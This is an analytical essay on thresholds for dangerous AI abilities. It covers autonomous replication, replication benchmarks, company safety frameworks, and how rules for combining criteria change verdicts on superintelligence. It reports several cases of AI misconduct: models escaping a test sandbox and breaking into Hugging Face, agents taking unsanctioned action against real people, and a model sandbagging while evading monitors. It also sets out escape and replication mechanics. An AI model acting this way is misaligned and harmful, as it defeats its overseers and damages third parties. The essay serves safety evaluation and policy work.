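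No laboratory can test whether an AI would survive a worldwide effort to shut it down, so the evaluators made the threshold lenient. An AI meets it by going from one copy to a few, and testers assume it could then make many more. It must handle changes that might happen within a year, such as a website closing or some banks tightening their checks, but not a world in which everyone is on guard against bots. Where a realistic test would be illegal or unsafe, testers assume circumstances favour the AI. This leniency makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely.

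The proposal also separated necessary tasks from borderline ones. Almost any AI capable of ARA should be able to do necessary tasks, such as opening an email account and installing a small language model, but doing them proves little. Completing a $2,000 freelance job to build a website is a borderline task, because an AI might fail it and still support itself another way. A developer could promise that none of its models would pass more than, say, half of the borderline tasks. This lets the developer act before anyone has proved that a model is capable of ARA.

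*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* offers a simpler test of self-support. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, the AI must be able to earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help. An AI that passed might multiply exponentially, though according to the essay the number of copies would probably level off eventually.

Earnings are only half of the problem, because people will also be shutting copies down. The two can go into one formula, much like the reproduction number of a disease:

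$$R = \frac{(e - c)\,L}{k}$$

Here $e$ is what a copy earns per hour, $c$ is what it costs to run per hour, $L$ is the average number of hours before someone shuts it down, and $k$ is the cost of setting up a new copy. The population grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it stays below. Suppose a copy earns $1.10 an hour, costs $1 an hour to run and needs $24 to set up a successor. It must run for ten days to pay for that successor. If people shut copies down after five days on average, $R$ is 0.5 and the population shrinks, even though every copy makes a profit while it runs.

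The essay argues that ARA with full adaptation would be a point of no return, because nobody could delete every copy of the weights and the AI could spread again from any copy that survived. It puts the chance that this would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%. The claim about deletion is convincing, but a stored copy can spread again only if $R$ is still above 1 when somebody restarts it. By then people might find copies faster, or employers might check who they were hiring. "Full adaptation" includes the ability to get round such measures, so the conclusion follows largely from the definition. The essay expresses less certainty about AIs that adapt incompletely, and says that people could probably stop early versions that caused enough disruption.

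### What replication tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the parts of replication separately. Its *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. The first corresponds to copying out, and the other three are parts of hidden running and self-support. AISI reasons that a model that can't do one of the parts probably can't replicate on its own. Passing every part would not prove that a model can replicate, because it might fail to combine them.

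The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, or on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. A model gets credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a better than even chance of getting credit. The measure is fair for an AI that can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

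AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on 11 of the 20 groups had risen quickly, from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. A separate benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication, including models losing track of earlier information.

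By May 2026, some models could complete a simplified version of the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get into a second machine, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
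| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring skill, but it greatly raises the success rate of GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 15%.

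The test was also much easier than a real escape. Each target had a deliberate weakness and no defences, nobody was looking for the copies, and the models did not have to pay for anything. The results therefore cover the technical part of running in secret, but not the ability to avoid detection. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own. One small Qwen model succeeded in copying its own weights in 33% of runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, so a repeat of the test would probably produce higher scores.

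While these scores were rising, both companies gave replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally required ASL-3 protections for a model capable of autonomous replication. In 2024 it made the ability a "checkpoint" that did not require those protections, and in 2026 it removed the ability from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists ARA as a research category, an area that could pose severe risks but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. A high replication score therefore no longer triggers safeguards by itself at either company.

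### The July 2026 incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models left their test environment during an evaluation in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was clearly a breakout, but OpenAI's account does not mention the models copying out their own weights or paying for their own computing power, and OpenAI could still end the evaluation runs.

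The incident's relation to hidden running is less obvious. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible. The models thus acted unnoticed by OpenAI, while running on its computers, but not by Hugging Face. A definition that includes the word "unnoticed" should specify who has to notice, and whether they must also identify the AI.

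Nobody had called these models superintelligent, so breakout can't be sufficient for superintelligence in any ordinary sense of the word. It could still be a warning sign. In another incident, in 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Self-support is still a much more plausible candidate for a superintelligent ability, and there is no evidence that the OpenAI models achieved it.

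A list without breakout would also have a serious gap, because the models harmed another company without meeting any of the higher degrees. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, observes that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Bailey wrote this a month before OpenAI published its full account, but if the observation holds, regulators in those states would have had to learn of the breakout from the companies' voluntary announcements. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of Congress responded with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the incident as an example.

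Earlier in 2026, before the July incident, OpenAI argued that its framework required certain safeguards against misaligned models only if a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the models in the incident reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition.

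### The same model in different containers

All four degrees share a difficulty, because escape depends on both the model and its container. The container includes the software around the model, the network, any monitoring and the people who might carry out its requests. The same model, with the same weights, can escape from one laboratory and fail to escape from another.

*RepliBench* found that models could copy weights out when security was simple, but AISI reports that they struggled against more realistic defences. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These changed the model's inclination rather than its skill, but an escape requires both.

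An AI that could copy itself out of one company might have no chance at another that limits outgoing data more tightly. Copying one terabyte of model weights takes about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the company allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, the same copy takes 100 days, and security staff have that long to notice it.

Two models can't always be ranked by their ability to escape unless the container is specified, because a different container can reverse their order. Suppose one model is good at persuading people and another is good at finding software flaws. The first may escape from a laboratory with excellent software and gullible staff, while the second may escape from one with old software and careful staff.

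This dependence on the container is useful to a company deciding whether to run a particular model, because the company needs to know whether its own container will hold and can improve it if it won't. But the dependence is awkward for a definition of superintelligence. A mediocre model could qualify because its developer was careless, and a superintelligence could stop qualifying when someone updated the container's software.

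A definition can avoid this by naming a standard container. It might require the AI to copy a dummy file as large as its own weights out of a specified network before a particular monitoring system and a team of five guards stop it. The network's software would be updated to a set date. The definition would also set the number of attempts, the time allowed and the success rate required. Testers could then compare models from different companies, and they could use the dummy file to run the test without risking real weights.

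A standard container soon stops resembling real ones. If its software stays fixed, researchers will publish flaws in it, later models will learn about them in training, and escape will become easier for reasons that have little to do with general ability. If testers keep updating the software, they can't compare this year's result with last year's. They could build several containers of increasing strength, report the strongest one each model escapes, and replace the weakest as they age. That would keep results partly comparable, but testers would have more containers to build and maintain.

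Publishing the design would also let developers train their models on it, deliberately or not. Keeping it secret would prevent this, but then outsiders could not check whether the container was any good. Either way, a model that failed to escape from the standard container might still escape from its developer's weaker one, so the developer could not use the result as proof of its own security.

Testers would also need many attempts. If a model never escapes in 20 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a company that ran the model 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one escape, assuming the runs were independent. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

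Finally, the test itself could cause an escape, as the July incident showed. Testers would have to put the standard container inside a second one they were sure the model couldn't defeat. The strength of that outer container limits which models they can test safely. In October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its own evaluations and said there was still work to do.

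## How a threshold is tested and declared crossed

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the twelve on 65 criteria, point out that new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. But each company still writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

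Seven steps lead from a feared harm to a decision. The table shows these steps for cyberattack, using OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a company's public account of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

| Step | OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Feared outcome | an attack that spreads by itself through common software, disrupts critical infrastructure or costs the financial system billions |
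| Ability | finding unknown software flaws and breaking in through them |
| Level | doing this in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Stand-in task | breaking into a browser and an operating system in a laboratory |
| Test with elicitation | Astra gets web access, research tools and up to 64 helper agents |
| Safety margin | stricter security as soon as OpenAI cannot rule the level out |
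| Decision | OpenAI's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |

A break-in staged in a laboratory is only a stand-in for an attack on a real power company, whose staff might notice and respond. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model may do badly because it had poor tools or too little time.

The safety margin allows for abilities a test missed and for changes that may come before the next test. Suppose models gain five points a month on some test, the company tests every four months, and better tools could add another ten points. The company should then act when a model scores 30 points below the level it fears. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for this purpose. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, but Google judged that it had not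 reached the critical level.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model could carry out serious cyberattacks. They can give it an easy test, such as questions about software flaws, or a hard one, such as a real break-in.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
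|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 1% | 41% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 18% | 96% |

A model that fails the easy test is almost certainly not dangerous, because dangerous models hardly ever fail it, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. Passing the hard test shows that a model is dangerous, but a model that fails it could easily still be dangerous.

As models improve, they all begin to pass the easy tests, so a company may be unable to rule out a danger long before it can confirm it. Anthropic was in this position with biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI with cyberattacks in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level. A safety margin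 is meant to allow precautions before a threshold is confirmed, and OpenAI began tightening security at the first announcement.

Developers can also rule out a danger by comparing one model with another. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This method is reasonable and takes little effort, but it works only if Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the tests cover the relevant abilities.

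Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no answers. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 emphasizes overall risk assessments, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports.

### Thresholds for cyberattack and AI research

The wording below comes from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google's framework of September 2025. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break in, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system is one with strong defences.

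| Company and level | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | makes zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | is a superhuman research scientist; or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
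| Anthropic | no threshold | could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress |
| Google, critical | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | has substantially accelerated AI progress; or could replace any Google team working on AI at about the same cost |

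*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber level as vague and the Critical level as extremely high, adding that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that, because models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, OpenAI should specify what more a "superhuman research-scientist" would have to do.

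Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. If computing power and algorithms normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling.

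Anthropic may already be close to this threshold. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year, with AI probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Whether this counts as crossing the threshold depends partly on whether the year before is the right baseline. Even if it does count, a doubled pace would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires progress five times as fast as in 2024.

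The companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one, as it does for biology. Google reviews a structured argument for safety before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. For AI research, it extends the review to large-scale use inside the company.

If a model crosses Anthropic's research threshold, the company plans to:

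- fund ambitious projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems
- test the model's behaviour and motives systematically
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish the results, with review by at least one independent expert

Beyond the company's own plans, the policy recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to make a strong argument that even its own staff could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying development if necessary when it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

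Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but it hasn't named a result that would count as crossing a threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports the strongest overall cyber results of any models it had released.

### How Astra crossed the cyber threshold

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, which dated from 2023, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in.

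The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

In the laboratory, experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke through a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public one. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

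Irregular, an outside security company, set 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This evidence is strong, but it only loosely matches the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes two of its own. It seems to have declared the threshold crossed despite this doubt, which was sensible because the alternative was to release such a model with weaker safeguards.

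The same wording had drawn criticism in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High at the time. Fortune quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that OpenAI needed to explain the threshold much better if an escape and an attack on another company did not cross it. Fortune also suggested that only a more severe kind of flaw might count, such as one giving deep control of an operating system, and Astra has since found a flaw of that kind.

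Crossing the threshold delayed Astra by a few weeks. OpenAI paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new security rules, encrypted its weights and began monitoring its reasoning and actions for signs of danger. Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would initially get access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI therefore had to decide what was adequate and whether it had done enough while a major product was awaiting release.

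### Astra's tests on AI research

OpenAI used five tests for what it calls AI self-improvement. The most realistic one uses 41 bugs that came up in OpenAI's own experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), which is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as indicating High capability.

With only 41 bugs, each one counts for 2.4 percentage points. A score of 32 is compatible with a true success rate of about 63 to 88%, so the test can't establish which side of the mark a model is on if its score is close to it. The test also measures only part of what the High level describes. OpenAI chose debugging as an early sign of research ability, but a debugging score doesn't measure how much more a researcher gets done with Astra's help.

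The other four tests cover more of the work:

- KernelGen 1P asks the model to write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. Astra did well.
- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model on one chip. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The best human solution cuts the training time by 72.38%, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast as the starting program.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours to improve a small open-weight model at a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding.
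- MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems from machine-learning competitions, some of them set in 2026.

OpenAI warns that success on NanoGPT doesn't show that a system can design and run the training of a frontier model, where mistakes cost far more and many problems appear only at scale.

The company had already replaced two older tests. Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that their scores hardly distinguished them. OPQA contained some problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, which makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

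OpenAI staff use their judgement to choose the tests, set the marks and decide what mixed results mean. Outsiders checked Astra's abilities in biology and cyberattack, but the section on self-improvement describes only OpenAI's own testing. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found the same gap in the GPT-5.5 system card and argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

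Anthropic has relied more openly on staff judgement. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of Anthropic's automated research tests, so the company based its decision mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined tests, another staff survey and examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers.

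Such surveys are useful because people who work with a model every day notice failures that no benchmark covers. But 16 respondents is a small sample, and employees know that a "yes" could slow down their own company. A survey would be more convincing if outsiders could read the same examples and judge for themselves.

### How tests go wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can detect weak elicitation when a change in method produces a large change in score. Astra's system card reports an average success rate of 59% per attempt in one of Irregular's tests of long attacks, but Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. The second figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

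How refusals are counted can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. On a test of biology laboratory problems, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after adjustment for refusals. Both scores were above OpenAI's mark of 36.4%, but if the mark had been 50%, Astra would have exceeded it only after the adjustment.

A strangely low score can also be a sign of a faulty test. One of OpenAI's biology tests listed five proteins, only one of which would bind to its target. Picking one at random should succeed about 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. This may be partly because OpenAI had not told the models how many proteins were correct. Some earlier versions of Astra had inferred this number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

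Another problem is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Park reports in *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that Apollo Research found Astra aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Awareness alone doesn't lower a score, since a model may recognize a test and still perform at its full ability.

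A model can lower its test score by holding back on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. In the earlier example, a model that failed the easy test still had a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models deliberately failed one test in five, that chance would rise to 18%. Sandbagging can't make an incapable model pass, so a working exploit remains good evidence of danger. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging by comparing test scores with how well the model does similar work in ordinary use.

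Saturation is much easier to see. OpenAI retired two cyber tests it had used to assess High capability because models now scored too well on them. A saturated test can't rule out danger or show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures. Replacing the test solves both problems, but older models must also take the new test to show how fast the ability is growing.

### Changing the thresholds

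A company that can rewrite its thresholds can avoid crossing them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced four risk levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. On August 18, 2026, 11 days after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels. However, OpenAI judged Astra by the existing wording.

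Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the company's own plans and its separate recommendations for the industry. Both companies no longer treat a high score for autonomous replication as enough to trigger safeguards.

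The developers reply that thresholds have to change as understanding grows. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, but it hopes to become more specific over time. OpenAI says much the same about its newest biology tests, whose cutoffs it set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

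This is a good defence of changing the tests. Fixed tests saturate, leak into training data or turn out to contain mistakes, and a company that refused to replace them would soon have no useful measurements. It is a weaker defence of reducing what a company must do once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic's main argument for that change is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but the argument is about what rivals will do and would apply just as well if the original threshold had been perfectly accurate.

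OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends structured safety documentation, ideally a full evidence-based argument, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would shift the burden of proof for every such run, regardless of which thresholds the model had crossed.

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each of a series of shared thresholds that their safeguards were adequate. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures general ability, so it might catch a danger that nobody had thought to list, but it can't show what the danger is. OpenAI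 has not specified the exact threshold.

### A framework for judging claims about AGI

Claims that AGI has arrived raise the same questions about who sets the bar and who may move it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a procedure for judging the definitions behind such claims. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

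- testability: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- generality: whether the AI must succeed across a range of fields fixed in advance, or in conditions it was not prepared for
- autonomy: whether the definition is clear about the AI's need to set its own goals
- standard: whether it specifies whom or what the AI must match
- stability: whether results stay comparable over time, with every change on record and applied only to later results

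An unscored audit also covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones refuses to total the ratings because a sum would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

| Definition of AGI | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
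| Beats humans at many cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Does most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Reaches a level of performance and generality (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matches a well-educated adult across the main human cognitive abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial |
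| Learns unfamiliar skills efficiently (François Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A further position, that a single shared definition is neither available nor desirable, scores low on testability and can't be rated on the rest.

Aguilera Briones then applies the procedure to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeds only under the first definition in the table, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. It fails the fourth definition, which also refers to a well-educated adult, because that definition requires the AI to match the adult across the whole range of abilities, and the systems studied in 2025 had serious gaps, particularly in long-term memory.

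The evidence behind these verdicts dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has since scored highly on the later ARC-AGI-3, so the claim might now do better under Chollet's definition and still fail under another. The ratings of the definitions don't depend on how good the models are, but Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and acknowledges that others still need to test whether they would give the same ratings.

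The procedure is meant for public verdicts, such as whether AGI has arrived under a contract. Aguilera Briones notes that some false alarms are acceptable for a threshold meant to trigger protection early but not for a public verdict. OpenAI's evidence on Astra was enough to justify adding safeguards, but two laboratory targets would be weak support for a public claim that the model could break into many of the world's best-defended systems.

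## Requiring all the criteria, any one of them, or a total score

A definition of superintelligence with several criteria can require all of them, accept any one of them, or combine them into a single score. People who agree about an AI's abilities can therefore disagree about whether it is superintelligent if their definitions combine the criteria differently.

Suppose forecasters give the best AI of some future year a 50% chance of having crossed the biology threshold, 40% for strategy, 10% for self-sufficiency and 90% for escape. These figures are invented. If the four are independent, the chance that the AI has crossed all of them, and the chance that it has crossed at least one, are:

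$$P(\text{all}) = 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.018$$

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - (0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.973$$

The same four forecasts therefore put the chance of superintelligence at 1.8% or 97.3%, depending on the rule.

At the other extreme, the thresholds could be fully dependent, so any AI that crosses a harder one has also crossed every easier one. Requiring all the criteria is then the same as requiring the hardest, and requiring any one of them is the same as requiring the easiest.

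| Rule | If independent | If fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.8% | 10% |
| At least three | 22.7% | 40% |
| At least two | 68.2% | 50% |
| Any one | 97.3% | 90% |

Dependence narrows the gap between "all" and "any", but it is still 80 percentage points.

A single item can also have a large effect on the result. Dropping self-sufficiency from the independent case raises the chance under "all" from 1.8% to 18%, and dropping escape lowers the chance under "any" from 97.3% to 73%. Someone can therefore get a later date for superintelligence by adding a hard item to an "all" list, or an earlier one by adding an easy item to an "any" list, without changing their mind about AI.

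A definition that requires all of its criteria can be easier to meet than one that requires any one of its criteria, if the first set is easier. If an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each of three easy criteria, and the chances are independent, it has a 73% chance of meeting all three. If it has a 5% chance of meeting each of two hard criteria, also independent, its chance of meeting at least one is just under 10%.

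Test errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose each test misses a real ability 10% of the time and wrongly detects an absent one 5% of the time. An AI with all four abilities will fail at least one test 34% of the time, so the "all" rule will often miss it. An AI with none of them will pass at least one test 19% of the time, so the "any" rule will often raise a false alarm. This makes "any" better suited to triggering early precautions and "all" better suited to publicly declaring that superintelligence has arrived.

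### Using one ability to gain the rest

The best argument for requiring only one criterion is Bostrom's, that an AI with one superpower could use it to acquire the others. An AI that was superb at hacking could steal money and computing power and pay people for the skills it lacked. If so, an AI would meet a definition that required all the criteria only after the best time to stop it had passed.

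In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe another route that they think could lead to superintelligence, through AI research. They call an AI "recursive" if it can do all of AI research and development alone and create markedly more advanced systems. They think such an AI might arrive before or after AGI.

Chojecki (2025) tries to prove something similar in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. His scale rates AI on ten abilities, including planning, memory, tool use and skill at improving itself. It is named after the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. His theorem states that a self-improving system at level 3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach superintelligence at level 5 after using a finite amount of resources.

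The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that every ability still below its threshold rises by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources the AI uses. An ability that is 0.3 below its threshold and gains at least 0.01 per unit must then reach it within 30 units. People who doubt that one ability leads to the rest are doubting this assumption. For example, being good at AI research doesn't by itself give a system reliable robot hands. The theorem also assumes that the system's overall score rises faster and faster. The score can't exceed 1, so the acceleration must eventually stop, and the theorem applies only if it lasts long enough.

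Some abilities are also much more useful than others for gaining the rest. Hacking, persuasion and AI research all bring in resources or skills. Escape gives an AI more places to run but doesn't make it better at biology. Self-sufficiency gives it time, which is useful only if it can learn. The argument therefore supports an "any" rule for some items, and an author should say which ones.

The AI also needs enough time to gain the missing abilities before people stop it. An AI that could turn stolen computing power into new skills within a week would be very hard to stop. If it needed a year and people usually found stolen computing power within a month, its hacking ability would still be dangerous but probably wouldn't lead to the other abilities.

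### Narrow tools and mixed rules

The argument for requiring all the criteria is that a narrow tool can meet one of them. A specialized protein-design program might meet the biology criterion, and an ordinary computer worm can already copy itself to outside machines and run there unnoticed. Calling either one superintelligent would make the word useless, and a law that did so might ban drug design or antivirus research.

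A list can avoid both problems by mixing the rules. It might require strategic ability together with at least one way of acting on the world, either biology or escape. The strategy requirement excludes the protein program and the worm. In the earlier example, the chance of meeting this definition is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.38$$

if the abilities are independent, and 40% if they are fully dependent. The two answers are close because the AI will almost certainly meet the second part, so nearly everything depends on strategy. But strategy is the hardest of the four abilities to measure, so the rule would be sensible in principle and difficult to apply.

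Authors can also keep the items separate. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Self-Sustaining AI" separately from AGI and superintelligence. A government could then respond to an AI that can engineer a pandemic without first deciding whether it is superintelligent. This seems the best choice when each danger needs a different response, though it doesn't help a legislator who wants to ban superintelligence itself.

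### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of three characteristics:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives
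- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
- it might be able to change or improve itself, without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight"

Requiring all three criteria makes the definition strict, but the third is loosely worded. An AI only has to "potentially" have a capacity that could "plausibly" get around human control, and an agent that can rewrite its own instructions might qualify. The words "can easily be modified" widen the definition further, since they could cover a model that lacks an ability on release but gains it after a little extra training. The bill doesn't specify how much modification is "easy".

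The definition also has little direct effect, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose staff would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent and propose responses, possibly including nationalization. Developers would have to take part if they trained a system with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

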